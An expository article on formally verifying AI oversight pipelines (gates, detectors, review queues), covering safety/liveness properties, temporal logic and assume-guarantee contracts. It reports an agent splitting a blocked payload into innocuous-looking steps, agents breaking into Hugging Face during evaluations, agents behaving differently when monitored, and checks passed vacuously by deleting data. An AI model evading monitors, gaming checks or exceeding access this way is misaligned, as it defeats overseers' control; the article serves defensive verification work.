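# Compositional verification of AI monitoring and oversight pipelines

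## What an oversight pipeline is and what it means to verify one

An oversight pipeline is the chain of software and people that detects, holds, reviews and decides on the actions of an AI system. Developers build them because AI systems now work as agents that run commands, edit code and call other services, often for hours with nobody watching. A typical pipeline has a program that can stop an action, a detector that flags suspicious ones, a queue of flagged cases and people who decide on them. Each part can work as intended while the pipeline fails, for instance because flagged cases pile up in a queue that nobody reads.

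Verification, in computer science, means proving that every possible run of a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing examines only some of the runs. Verification is compositional when the proof about the whole system follows from separate proofs about its parts. Whether or not it is compositional, the proof is about a model of the system, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model fits. The theory dates back to the 1970s and to work on programs that run side by side and exchange data. An oversight pipeline has the same form, except that some of its processes are people.

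### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a session ends, it reads the full history: the messages, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts), the tool calls and the tools' output. Within 30 minutes it assigns the session a category and a severity level, and it alerts staff to suspicious cases, which are the only ones people see.

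Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, at most one session in ten thousand, triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked the agent. These alerts, six or seven a day, went to two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. In one case an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, building a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its own developer prompt had encouraged this and rewrote the prompt. Such incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

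The 30-minute limit covers only the monitor's work; IT Brief UK reports no limit on how long a person then took to decide. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from bespoke or local setups, ran outside the monitor's coverage, but if that share refers to sessions, it could still mean tens of thousands of sessions. OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how many bad sessions the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but employees report only what they notice.

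The March system checked sessions only after their actions had run. OpenAI has since made some checks happen earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who reviews what the agent was doing and lets it continue if the alarm was false. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI described that mode in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. After the incident, the company extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs and set response deadlines for the staff who receive alerts.

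### A pipeline with five modules

One example is a pipeline that holds every action until the detector or a person releases it. It has five modules, which are parts with defined interfaces. The agent belongs to the pipeline's environment and is not a module, and it may propose anything at any time.

| Module | What it does | Events it takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Holds each proposed action, executes it after a clearance or an approval, discards it after a denial | propose, clear, approve, deny, execute |
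| Detector | Examines each held action and clears or flags it | propose, clear, flag |
| Queue | Stores flagged actions until a reviewer is free | flag, take |
| Reviewers | Take flagged actions from the queue and approve or deny them | take, approve, deny |
| Log | Records every event | all |

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a directory. The gate holds the command while the detector examines it. If the detector clears the command, the gate executes it, and the run is propose, clear, execute. If the detector flags the command, it goes into the queue, and the gate executes it only after a reviewer takes it out and approves it. The model of the reviewers only needs to represent which action each reviewer has and whether they have decided on it. It can leave out how they think.

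The operator of this pipeline wants four things from it:

1. No-bypass: no action runs unless the detector cleared it or a reviewer approved it.
2. No-loss: every flagged action without a decision is in the queue or with a reviewer.
3. Eventual review: for every flagged action there comes a time when a reviewer decides it.
4. Timely resolution: within a fixed time T, a reviewer decides each flagged action or the pipeline denies it automatically.

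OpenAI's March system could not have met the no-bypass property, because it had no gate. Eventual review sets no time limit, so a pipeline meets it even if every flagged action waits a year. A pipeline can meet timely resolution, which does set a limit, without a person ever looking at the flagged action.

None of the four concerns whether the detector or the reviewers judge correctly, so an alert can get its review and still be misjudged. OpenAI recounts that on June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network of its research environment. Staff investigated, traced the activity to an evaluation run and advised that there was no need to stop it. About two weeks later, agents in such evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

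### Traces, properties and composition

A state of the pipeline is a snapshot of all its modules: which actions the gate holds, what the detector is examining, what is in the queue and in what order, what each reviewer is reviewing, and what the log contains. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, or the sequence of events that lead from one state to the next. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite by repeating the last state forever if a run stops. No pipeline runs forever, but Leslie Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, compares the convention to the infinite set of integers, which is a convenient abstraction even though nobody can write them all down.

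A property is a set of traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set, so it lacks the property if it can produce even one trace outside the set. "The detector misses a harmful action with probability below 1%" is a sensible requirement, but it is not a property in this sense, because it concerns how likely traces are, and no single trace can satisfy or violate it.

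Parallel composition builds the model of the whole pipeline from the models of its modules. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) distinguishes two main forms. In synchronous composition, all modules take a step at once, like circuits on a common clock. In asynchronous composition, one module takes a step while the others stay as they are. The model does not fix which module moves next, so it contains every order in which the modules could move. An oversight pipeline is much closer to the asynchronous form, since the detector may judge forty actions while a reviewer reads one.

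The model must also specify whether a handover between modules takes one step or several. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, uses the term "interleaving" for descriptions in which each step belongs to exactly one component, and points out that composition can also allow steps that several components perform jointly. If the detector in the example flagged an action in one step and the queue stored it in a later one, then between those steps the action would be flagged, undecided and in neither of the places that no-loss permits. Every trace with a flag in it would violate the requirement. The modules that share an event therefore perform it together, so one step flags the action, puts it into the queue and adds the entry to the log. Messages between real services take time to arrive and are sometimes lost, so a model of such services has to treat the message channel as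 part of the queue or as a separate module.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the division of properties into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) dates the exact definition of safety to Lamport's own work in 1984 and that of liveness to a 1985 paper by Alpern and Schneider, which also restated safety in a slightly more general form.

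Write S for the set of states, S^ω for the set of infinite sequences of states and S* for the set of finite ones. For a trace σ, let σᵢ be its first i states, and let αβ be the sequence α followed by β. Then a property P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S^ω: σᵢβ ∉ P

In words, if a trace violates P, it does so within a finite number of states, and no continuation can repair the violation. No-bypass is an example. A trace that violates it has a first state in which an action has run without clearance or approval. Anyone can tell from the log up to that state that the pipeline has failed, whatever happens afterwards.

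P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ P

Here every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies P. Eventual review is an example, because any finite trace, no matter how many flagged actions are still waiting, can be extended with a state in which reviewers have decided all of them. If no new flags follow, the extended trace satisfies the requirement. So no finite log can prove that a pipeline has violated eventual review.

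The continuation β in this definition may be any sequence of states, including one the pipeline could never produce. Suppose every reviewer has resigned and the operator will hire no others. Anyone who knows this can already tell that the pipeline fails eventual review. Eventual review is still a liveness property, because that classification depends on the set of traces that satisfy the requirement, not on any particular system.

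Many requirements mix the two kinds. "The gate holds an action until a verdict releases it" contains a safety part (the action does not run before a verdict) and a liveness part (a verdict comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They separated the two because the proofs differ. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a well-founded measure, a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

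Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, provides a short notation for such statements. The formula □F, read "always F", means that F is true now and at every later time. ◇F, read "eventually F", means that F is true now or at some later time. Either sign can define the other: ◇F is the same as ¬□¬F, "it is not the case that F is false forever". Let executed(a) be true from the moment action a runs, and let cleared(a), approved(a) and flagged(a) work in the same way; decided(a) becomes true when a reviewer approves or denies a. For every action a, the two requirements are then

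No-bypass: □(executed(a) ⇒ cleared(a) ∨ approved(a))

Eventual review: □(flagged(a) ⇒ ◇decided(a))

Without the outer □, the second formula would apply only to actions already flagged in the first state of the trace. Lamport reads the whole pattern as "flagged leads to decided".

The signs also combine, and their order changes the meaning. □◇(queue empty) means the queue is empty infinitely often, so at any point there is a later moment when nothing is waiting. ◇□(queue empty) means the queue eventually becomes empty and stays empty, which would suggest a problem if the pipeline were still receiving flags.

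### Why check the modules separately

The most direct way to verify the example would be to compose all five modules and search the combined system. Model checking does this automatically. Clarke's *Model Checking* describes it as an intelligent, exhaustive search that produces a trace of the failure when a requirement fails. Its main disadvantage is state explosion. Each state of the whole system combines one state from each module, so the number of possible states multiplies with every module added. Five modules with 100 states each have up to 100⁵ combinations, or 10 billion, and a sixth module of the same size raises the limit to a trillion. Checking the five modules separately would cover 500 states, plus any needed to describe each module's surroundings.

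A system with ten billion states can be small enough to verify. Berezin and colleagues reported in 1998 that symbolic methods, which represent sets of states by compact formulas, had verified systems with up to 10¹²⁰ states. They also warned that these formulas can grow exponentially with the size of the system. For a queue, 100 states is a very low figure. A queue that stores up to ten of twenty distinct actions, in order of arrival, has about 737 billion possible contents.

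The same growth limits testing. Lamport wrote that nobody can test a concurrent program exhaustively because it has an enormous number of possible execution sequences. If ten actions each pass through five events (propose, flag, take, approve, execute) and nothing restricts the order between actions, the events can occur in roughly 5 × 10⁴³ orders.

Size is one reason to verify a pipeline module by module, but for a small pipeline it may matter more that modules change at different times. OpenAI rewrote a developer prompt because of what its monitor had found, and after deploying its session-pausing monitor, it kept tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If the only proof is about the composed system, the verifier has to start over after every such change. If the proof is built from modules, a change to the detector requires rechecking only the detector, as long as it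 still meets its contract, which states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

Different modules also have different owners. The March system sent moderate alerts to two separate teams, and OpenAI notes that responding to misbehaving agents can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training. Some parts come from other companies. The package server through which the agents reached the internet in July was a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own systems. A supplier may be willing to state what its component guarantees but unwilling to share the internals that someone else would need to model it.

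Checking each component separately is not enough to verify the whole pipeline, though, and Lamport's first example in 1977 already showed why. In it, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and a consumer takes them out, much as the detector fills the queue and the reviewers empty it. Lamport wanted to prove that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The first step was to check each process by itself, attaching to every point in its flowchart an assertion that should be true there. But a step of one process might make false an assertion attached to the other, so a second round of checks had to look at both processes to rule that out.

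The 2024 Lamport retrospective describes how the same obstacle affected Susan Owicki and David Gries's method, which most people adopted. For sequential programs, Tony Hoare's logic lets a prover split a proof about a statement into independent proofs about its components. Owicki and Gries extended that logic to concurrent programs, but the proofs were no longer independent, because what one process had to satisfy depended on the assertions attached to the others.

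Later work is often summarized as showing that safety properties compose, while liveness properties depend on the whole system. If so, separate checks of the example pipeline's gate, detector, queue, reviewers and log can establish no-bypass but never eventual review. Is that summary correct, and what else does a proof about the whole chain need when separate checks are not enough?

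## Which oversight requirements are safety and which are liveness

The first three requirements of the example pipeline include two safety properties, no-bypass and no-loss, and one liveness property, eventual review. The test is whether a finite log could show a violation that no later event can repair.

| Requirement | Formula, for every action a | Finite log that shows a violation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
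| No-bypass | □(executed(a) ⇒ cleared(a) ∨ approved(a)) | a runs with no earlier clearance or approval | Safety |
| No-loss | □(flagged(a) ∧ ¬decided(a) ⇒ queued(a) ∨ taken(a)) | a has a flag and no decision, and is neither in the queue nor with a reviewer | Safety |
| Eventual review | □(flagged(a) ⇒ ◇decided(a)) | None | Liveness |

Here queued(a) is true while action a is in the queue, and taken(a) while a reviewer has it.

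An operator can't catch a breach of no-loss from the example's log, which records only events. If the queue drops an action when its server restarts, no event marks the loss, and the log looks the same as if the action were still waiting. To detect such losses, the operator has to log the contents of the queue as well. No-loss is still a safety property, because the definition refers to states, and the first state after the restart already violates the formula.

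A finite log is never enough to show that eventual review has been violated, because reviewers could still decide every waiting action later. It is also never enough to show that eventual review holds, because the next flagged action might wait forever. An unapproved execution in the log shows that no-bypass has been violated, but no finite log can show that no-bypass will always hold. Software that reads the log as it grows can therefore raise an alarm with certainty over an unapproved execution, but not over a missing review.

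According to Alpern and Schneider, formulas of this "leads to" form are liveness properties only if the second event can occur. If decided(a) were false in every state of the model, perhaps because the modeller had left out the reviewers' verdicts, the formula would reduce to □¬flagged(a), and a single flag would refute it.

The classification also depends on traces being infinite. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what LLM agents must do, and for finite plans it uses a variant that evaluates formulas over finite traces. In that variant, a plan that ends with a flagged action undecided violates the requirement of eventual review. The variant suits a single session with a clear end, but a pipeline that serves one session after another has no last state. If the operator cut its log at midnight, every action still in the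 queue would count as a violation.

Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that eventually finishes might take a billion years. It is useful in practice because proving that a program eventually finishes is easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, and a program that never finishes won't finish soon enough. Safety properties can't replace liveness, because a program that does nothing satisfies most of them. For example, a gate that never executes anything satisfies no-bypass. Timely resolution is a safety property because it sets a time limit T, and a log that runs past T with no decision or denial violates it.

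### Requirements that mix the two

An operator may want the gate to hold every flagged action until a reviewer decides on it, and also want a reviewer to eventually decide. The combined requirement is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but by Alpern and Schneider's theorem it is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The proof constructs both. Let C(P) be the set of traces whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some trace in P. C(P) contains P, and it is the smallest safety property that does. Let L contain every trace that is in P or outside C(P). Then

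C(P) ∩ L = (C(P) ∩ P) ∪ (C(P) ∩ ¬C(P)) = P

We still have to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace α has a continuation in L. If some trace in P begins with α, that trace is in L. If none does, every continuation of α is outside C(P) and therefore in L. Alpern and Schneider gave the argument in terms of topology, following a suggestion by Gordon Plotkin. In those terms, safety properties are the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are the dense ones.

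For the operator's requirement, C(P) contains all traces in which the gate never releases a flagged action before the decision, including those in which the action waits forever. L contains the traces in which every flagged action gets a decision. It also contains those in which the gate releases one too early, but only because the construction makes L as large as possible. Eventual review is a smaller set, and its intersection with C(P) is also P. The operator can therefore check the gate for premature releases and treat eventual review as a separate problem, which mainly concerns the queue and the reviewers.

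A tool can split a requirement into its safety and liveness parts. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) represent a property by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts the trace if the machine enters certain marked states infinitely often. For a single action, the operator's requirement needs three states: unflagged, waiting and decided. Unflagged and decided are marked. The waiting state has no transition for a premature release, so the machine rejects any trace that contains one. Marking the waiting state too gives the safety part, because the machine then accepts an endless wait. The liveness part keeps the original marks and adds a marked state that the machine enters after a premature release and never leaves.

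### Combining requirements and combining modules

The intersection of two safety properties is also a safety property. A trace that violates the intersection violates at least one of the two, and a finite prefix of the trace is enough to show the violation. So no-bypass and no-loss together form one safety property, and the result is still a safety property if the operator adds others.

Liveness properties are not closed under conjunction, which is why Plotkin disliked Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness. Suppose the security team requires that the gate eventually stays in strict mode forever, ◇□strict, and the product team requires that it eventually stays out of strict mode forever, ◇□¬strict. Any finite log can be continued to satisfy either requirement, but no trace satisfies both. Safety requirements can also contradict each other, as □strict and □¬strict do, but the first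 state of any trace already violates one of them, whereas no finite log violates either liveness requirement.

They also proved that if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For two different states x and y, the first property could be "no-bypass holds, or the pipeline eventually stays in x forever", and the second the same with y. No trace can stay in both x and y forever, so a trace that satisfies both properties satisfies no-bypass. Two liveness requirements may therefore together impose a prohibition whose violation shows up in a finite log, even though no finite log can show a violation of either requirement alone.

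These facts concern lists of requirements, whereas the common summary that safety composes and liveness does not is about modules. The two are connected because composing modules also means taking an intersection. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, treat the specification of a system as the conjunction of its components' specifications. Alur and Henzinger (1995), in *Local Liveness for Compositional Modeling of Fair Reactive Systems*, likewise treat parallel composition as the intersection of trace sets. For this to make sense, a module's trace set must contain every run in which that module follows its own rules, whatever the other modules do. Let D be the detector's trace set and M that of the other modules together. If the detector has property P unconditionally, then D ⊆ P, and so

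D ∩ M ⊆ P

The argument works for any kind of property. For example, reaching a verdict on every proposed action is a liveness property, and if the detector does this regardless of its surroundings, it also does it inside the pipeline. Eventual review is harder because no single module can guarantee it unconditionally. The queue cannot make reviewers take actions from it, and reviewers can only decide actions that the queue hands over.

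The proof is useful only if the composed system can still run. If D ∩ M is empty, it is a subset of every P, and the proof is worthless. The problem is harder to notice when only some traces disappear. Suppose the queue holds ten flagged actions and refuses any more, reviewers have stopped removing them, and the detector's specification requires a verdict on every proposed action and a flag for every suspicious one. When the agent proposes an eleventh suspicious action, no continuation satisfies all the specifications. The composed trace set therefore contains only runs with at most ten suspicious actions, and the detector reaches every verdict in those runs. The model excludes an eleventh suspicious action, although nothing in the real pipeline prevents the agent from proposing one.

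Alur and Henzinger discuss two conditions that exclude such cases. A complete system is machine-closed if every finite run can continue in a way that satisfies its liveness condition. A module with an environment needs to be receptive, meaning no environment can stop it from satisfying its liveness condition. A detector that a full queue can block is not receptive. For one standard form of liveness condition, the time needed to check receptiveness grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Alur and Henzinger propose a stricter condition, local receptiveness, which a verifier can check in linear time. Intersection preserves local receptiveness, so the verifier can check each constraint separately. The usual fairness assumptions, under which a step that keeps becoming possible eventually happens, satisfy this condition.

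### A catalogue of thirty properties

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists such requirements for systems in which several AI agents cooperate. Its first model describes a host agent, which divides a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. This model has 16 properties: six under liveness, five under safety, one under completeness, two under fairness and two under reachability. The second model follows a single sub-task from creation to completion or failure and has 14 properties: six under liveness, five under safety and three "transition constraints".

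The formulas use a branching-time logic, in which A means "on every run" and E "on some run", while G and F correspond to □ and ◇. Three of them, with the arguments of the second shortened, are:

- AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H): every user request eventually gets a response.
- AG(CL.invoke(EE) → VM(EE)): the host calls an external agent or tool only if that agent or tool has passed validation.
- EF(Resp_H): on some run, the host replies to the user.

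The first has the same form as eventual review, and the second resembles no-bypass. The catalogue's categories do not quite follow Alpern and Schneider's definitions. The completeness property and both fairness properties are liveness properties because they have the "leads to" form, and the transition constraints are safety properties because they restrict the next state. By those definitions, the catalogue has 15 liveness properties, 13 safety properties and two reachability properties, which are neither because no single trace can violate them. The third formula above requires only that some run from the start leads to a reply. Allegrini and colleagues describe it as meaning that a reply is always possible, which would be AG EF(Resp_H).

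Some of the formulas may also conflict. One requires that a ready sub-task which needs an outside agent is eventually dispatched, and another keeps a cancelled sub-task cancelled forever. If a user can cancel a ready sub-task before it is dispatched, any run in which this happens violates one of the two formulas. The model allows cancellation at "various points" without listing them. Another formula requires a sub-task to move from "retry scheduled" to "dispatching" in the very next state if the retry policy permits. This can hold for one sub-task alone, but in an asynchronous system another sub-task may move first, and then the next state still shows "retry scheduled". Lamport avoids this problem by counting a condition as a property only if repeating states cannot change whether it is true.

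Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but do not verify any system. Their case study assigns some of them to four control points and explains which attacks each should counter, assuming the validation module works. They leave deriving models from real code and checking them to future work. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) covers safety but defers liveness to a follow-up paper. In its architecture, a supervising agent enforces global invariants on every change of state.

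### Requirements that a useless pipeline satisfies

A detector that clears everything satisfies all four requirements of the example pipeline. No-bypass holds because every executed action has a clearance. The other three hold because they apply only to flagged actions, and there are none. Verifiers call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) illustrates it with the formula AG(req ⇒ AF ack), which holds in any system that never produces a request.

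Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for the same flaw in software that checks whether an AI agent has finished its task. They found 47 vacuous checks in a catalogue of their own that had already shipped and passed review. One tested whether a set of accounts had equal debits and credits and a category for every transaction, so an agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions. Another was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the series of court reports on its reference list, so it passed an invented case that cited an unlisted series. A detector that examines only the types of tool call it recognises would have the same weakness.

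Their remedy is to check first that there is something to check. In the pipeline, the operator cannot require a flag in every run, because the agent may do nothing suspicious. The operator can instead require that a flag be possible, EF flagged(a), which is a good use for reachability properties. The operator can also plant a harmful test action and require the detector to flag it. Requiring a minimum number of flags per week would be a poor choice, since a detector could reach it by flagging harmless actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly warn against existence checks that demand so much that they reject legitimate work.

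Eventual review is also weak if decided(a) becomes true when a reviewer clicks a button, because someone who approves forty actions in forty seconds then satisfies the requirement. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested when the party under examination controls the value that the check reads. In their software, a passing verdict had to include a non-empty reason, but the code relied on a value returned by the verdict object to determine whether the reason was empty, so an object written to return "no" passed. They recommend reading a value that the examined party does not control. For the pipeline, the review software could record when it displays the full case, and the operator could add the safety requirement □(decided(a) ⇒ displayed(a)). This excludes decisions on cases that nobody opened, but a reviewer can still open a case without reading it. A tamper-proof log does not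 prevent this, because it only preserves an accurate record of the clicks.

### Requirements that compare runs

An operator may also want the agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may detect monitoring and change its behaviour or hide its abilities. No set of allowed traces can express this requirement, so it is not a property in the sense used so far.

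No set of allowed traces can express the requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it is monitored. Consider three agents. One is always careful, one is always reckless, and the third is careful when monitored and reckless otherwise. The first two meet the requirement, so a set P that expressed it would have to contain all their traces. But each monitored trace of the third agent is also a trace of the careful one, and each unmonitored trace is also a trace of the reckless one. P would therefore contain all of the third agent's traces, and that agent would pass despite violating the requirement.

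Requirements of this type are hyperproperties. In the definition that *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) uses, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole trace set is one of the members. The logic in that paper, HyperLTL, has variables for traces. With π and π′ as two runs, the requirement becomes

∀π ∀π′: □(task_π = task_π′) ⇒ □(action_π = action_π′)

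The formula does not mention monitoring, so it applies to any two runs with the same task, including pairs in which only one is monitored. Two finite traces are enough to show a violation, so this is a 2-safety property. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) draws a similar line among authorization rules for AI agents. A monitor that sees one run at a time can enforce several classes of rule, but except in degenerate cases it cannot enforce rules about whether an assistant's choice of what to disclose reveals protected information. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a single trace from a black box generally cannot serve as evidence for a requirement that compares runs, although a monitor with knowledge of how the system works can sometimes overcome this.

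*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes self-composition, which a verifier with a model of the agent can use to treat two copies of the system as one larger system. The comparison then becomes an ordinary property of single traces of the pair. Language models complicate this because they usually generate text partly at random, so two runs may differ even when both are monitored. A weaker requirement that allows for randomness is that for every unmonitored run, there must be some monitored run with the same task and the same actions. Plain self-composition can't check this requirement, and no finite collection of finite logs can refute it, since the matching run may be one that nobody has observed. The requirement also doesn't compare how often actions occur, so an agent could satisfy it while deleting files in half of its unmonitored runs and in one monitored run in a million.

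## Proving safety requirements one module at a time

If a module has a property regardless of what its surroundings do, it keeps that property in any pipeline, but few modules are so independent. For example, a gate that runs the actions reviewers approve depends on the approvals it receives, and an approval is useful only if the gate still holds the action the reviewer read. A contract states this dependence as an assumption E about the module's surroundings and a guarantee M that the module meets if E holds.

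A module cannot enforce its own assumption. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a system that assumes its user never presses two keys at once. The system cannot stop the user from doing so, and if the user does, the contract no longer requires anything of the system.

Contracts for the example pipeline need more detail about the gate. Suppose it keeps each proposed action in a numbered slot. Each proposal counts as a separate action, even if it repeats the text of an earlier one, and changing any character makes it a different action. The queue contains only slot numbers. When a reviewer takes a slot number, the review software copies the action from that slot to the reviewer's screen.

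A "ruling" is a clearance, an approval or a denial. Each ruling contains a slot number and the action it is about, but the gate uses only the slot number. After a clearance or approval for slot 7, the gate runs whatever is in slot 7. After a denial, it discards the contents and can reuse the slot.

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees | Who meets the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | An action stays in its slot during the examination | Each clearance names the action then in the slot; each action gets at most one clearance or flag | Gate |
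| Queue | Each action gets at most one flag | At most one reviewer has an action at a time | Detector |
| Reviewers | An action stays in its slot until the reviewer decides; no other reviewer has it | Each approval or denial names the action then in the slot | Gate, queue |
| Gate | Each ruling names the action then in the slot | An action stays in its slot, unaltered, until a ruling names it; the gate runs it only after a clearance or approval that names it | Detector, reviewers |

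### The plain rule

The simplest way to combine contracts is a chain, in which each module relies only on modules before it:

- Module 1 guarantees M₁ without any assumption.
- M₁ implies E₂.
- Module 2 guarantees M₂ if E₂ holds.

Every trace of the combined system then satisfies M₁, therefore E₂, and therefore M₂. In the pipeline, the detector never flags an action twice, whatever the other modules do. The queue therefore never contains the same action twice, so two reviewers never have the same action.

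Abadi and Lamport point out that Hoare's logic has a rule of this form for running one program after another. What is true when the first program ends must imply what the second requires when it starts. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of property, so a chain works for liveness properties as well as safety properties.

A chain cannot cover the gate and the reviewers, because each relies on the other. Suppose a reviewer means to deny the action in slot 9 but sends the number 7 by mistake. The gate discards the action in slot 7 and puts the agent's next command there. A careful colleague who is still reading the old action from slot 7 then approves it, and the gate instead runs the new command, which nobody has approved.

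### The circular rule

Two one-line programs from the 1995 paper by Abadi and Lamport show why circular reliance can still be sound. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The first keeps c at 0 as long as d is 0, and the second keeps d at 0 as long as c is 0. Since both variables start at 0, the two programs together keep them at 0.

This conclusion is justified by the order of events. The first program to write anything other than 0 would break its guarantee while the other program's guarantee still held, and its contract rules that out. Logic alone is not enough, since "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false. The argument does not work for a pair of guarantees such as "c eventually equals 1", because a program does not break them at any particular step.

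The exact contract, which I write as E ⊳ M, is:

For every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states of a trace, then M holds for the first n + 1.

A property "holds for the first n states" if some continuation of those states satisfies it. If the assumption E holds for the first n states, the guarantee M must hold for at least the first n + 1. If E holds for the whole trace, M must too. With n = 0, the contract requires M to hold in the first state regardless of the environment.

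Now suppose that one module satisfies M₂ ⊳ M₁ and the other M₁ ⊳ M₂. The proof that the system satisfies both guarantees is an induction on the length of the trace:

1. Both guarantees hold for the first 0 states, because there is nothing yet that could violate them.
2. If both hold for the first n states, each contract extends its own guarantee to state n + 1.
3. Both therefore hold for every finite beginning of the trace. A trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that already violates it, so the whole trace satisfies both guarantees.

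The last step is the only one that needs safety.

In 1993 Abadi and Lamport wrote a contract as the ordinary implication E ⇒ M. They later noted that this form also admits traces in which the module breaks its guarantee M before its surroundings break the assumption E. If the gate ran an unapproved command on Monday and a reviewer sent a misdirected ruling on Tuesday, the implication would be true of that trace because the misdirected ruling makes E false.

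The 1993 theorem is still correct, because no real module can use the loophole. A module does not control its surroundings, so its behavior cannot depend on whether they will fail later. To make that argument, Abadi and Lamport had to label every change of state with the "agent" responsible for it. The 1995 form rules out the unwanted traces by definition, permits the same implementations, and leads to simpler proof rules.

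The 1995 Composition Theorem covers any number of modules and also lets the system as a whole have a contract E ⊳ M. As before, C(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P. The theorem has three hypotheses:

(1) C(E) ∧ C(M₁) ∧ … ∧ C(Mₙ) ⇒ Eᵢ, for every module i

(2a) C(E)₊ᵥ ∧ C(M₁) ∧ … ∧ C(Mₙ) ⇒ C(M)

(2b) E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ M

If the hypotheses hold, the contracts E₁ ⊳ M₁, …, Eₙ ⊳ Mₙ together imply E ⊳ M. Hypothesis (1) requires every module's assumption to follow from the modules' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world. The subscript in (2a) means that if E ever fails, the variables v stop changing from then on. This is a way to express that M stays true for one more step.

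The left side of (1) contains only the safety parts of the guarantees, so in practice the theorem applies only when the assumptions are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness. In the example pipeline, all the guarantees are safety properties, and E is "true" because the agent may propose anything at any time. The hypotheses then require only that the guarantees imply the requirement and every assumption in the table.

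### A proof of no-bypass

Let G be the gate's guarantee from the table, and let R be the combined guarantee of the detector and reviewers that every ruling names the action in the slot when the ruling is issued. The proof requires the gate to satisfy R ⊳ G and the detector and reviewers to satisfy G ⊳ R.

To check the gate, suppose that every ruling in the first n states named the action in its slot. Three kinds of step to state n + 1 could affect G:

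- The gate runs an action. Its program does this only if the slot carries a mark from a clearance or approval. That ruling came earlier, so it named the action in the slot, and the gate never edits or refills a marked slot.
- The gate empties or refills a slot. It empties a slot only after running the action or after a denial, which by assumption named that action, and it puts new actions only into empty slots.
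- A ruling arrives. In this step the gate only marks the slot. Even if the ruling names the wrong action, the gate has not yet run or discarded anything, so G still holds in state n + 1.

This establishes R ⊳ G. The last case provides the extra step that the contract requires.

To check the reviewers, suppose that G holds for the first n states and that a reviewer rules on slot 7 in the next step. The review software copied the action from slot 7 when the reviewer took it, and puts that copy into the ruling. Nobody else has had the action since then, by the chain from detector to queue to reviewers, so no other ruling has named it. G then implies that the action is still in slot 7, so the ruling names it correctly. The same argument applies to the detector, which alone has the action until it clears or flags it. If the gate takes the step to state n + 1 instead, that step contains no ruling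 and cannot violate R, which completes the proof of G ⊳ R.

G and R hold throughout every trace, by induction. In the first state, all slots are empty and nobody has ruled on anything, so both hold. If both hold for the first n states, the gate's contract extends G to state n + 1 and the other contract extends R. Now take any state in which executed(a) is true. The gate ran a at some earlier step, and by G, a clearance or approval that named a came before that. So cleared(a) ∨ approved(a) is true, as no-bypass requires.

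No part of the proof examined the combined states of all the modules. The proof also did not cover whether the reviewers judge well. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system whose developers verified its core in the proof language Lean, has the same limit. It checks that an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

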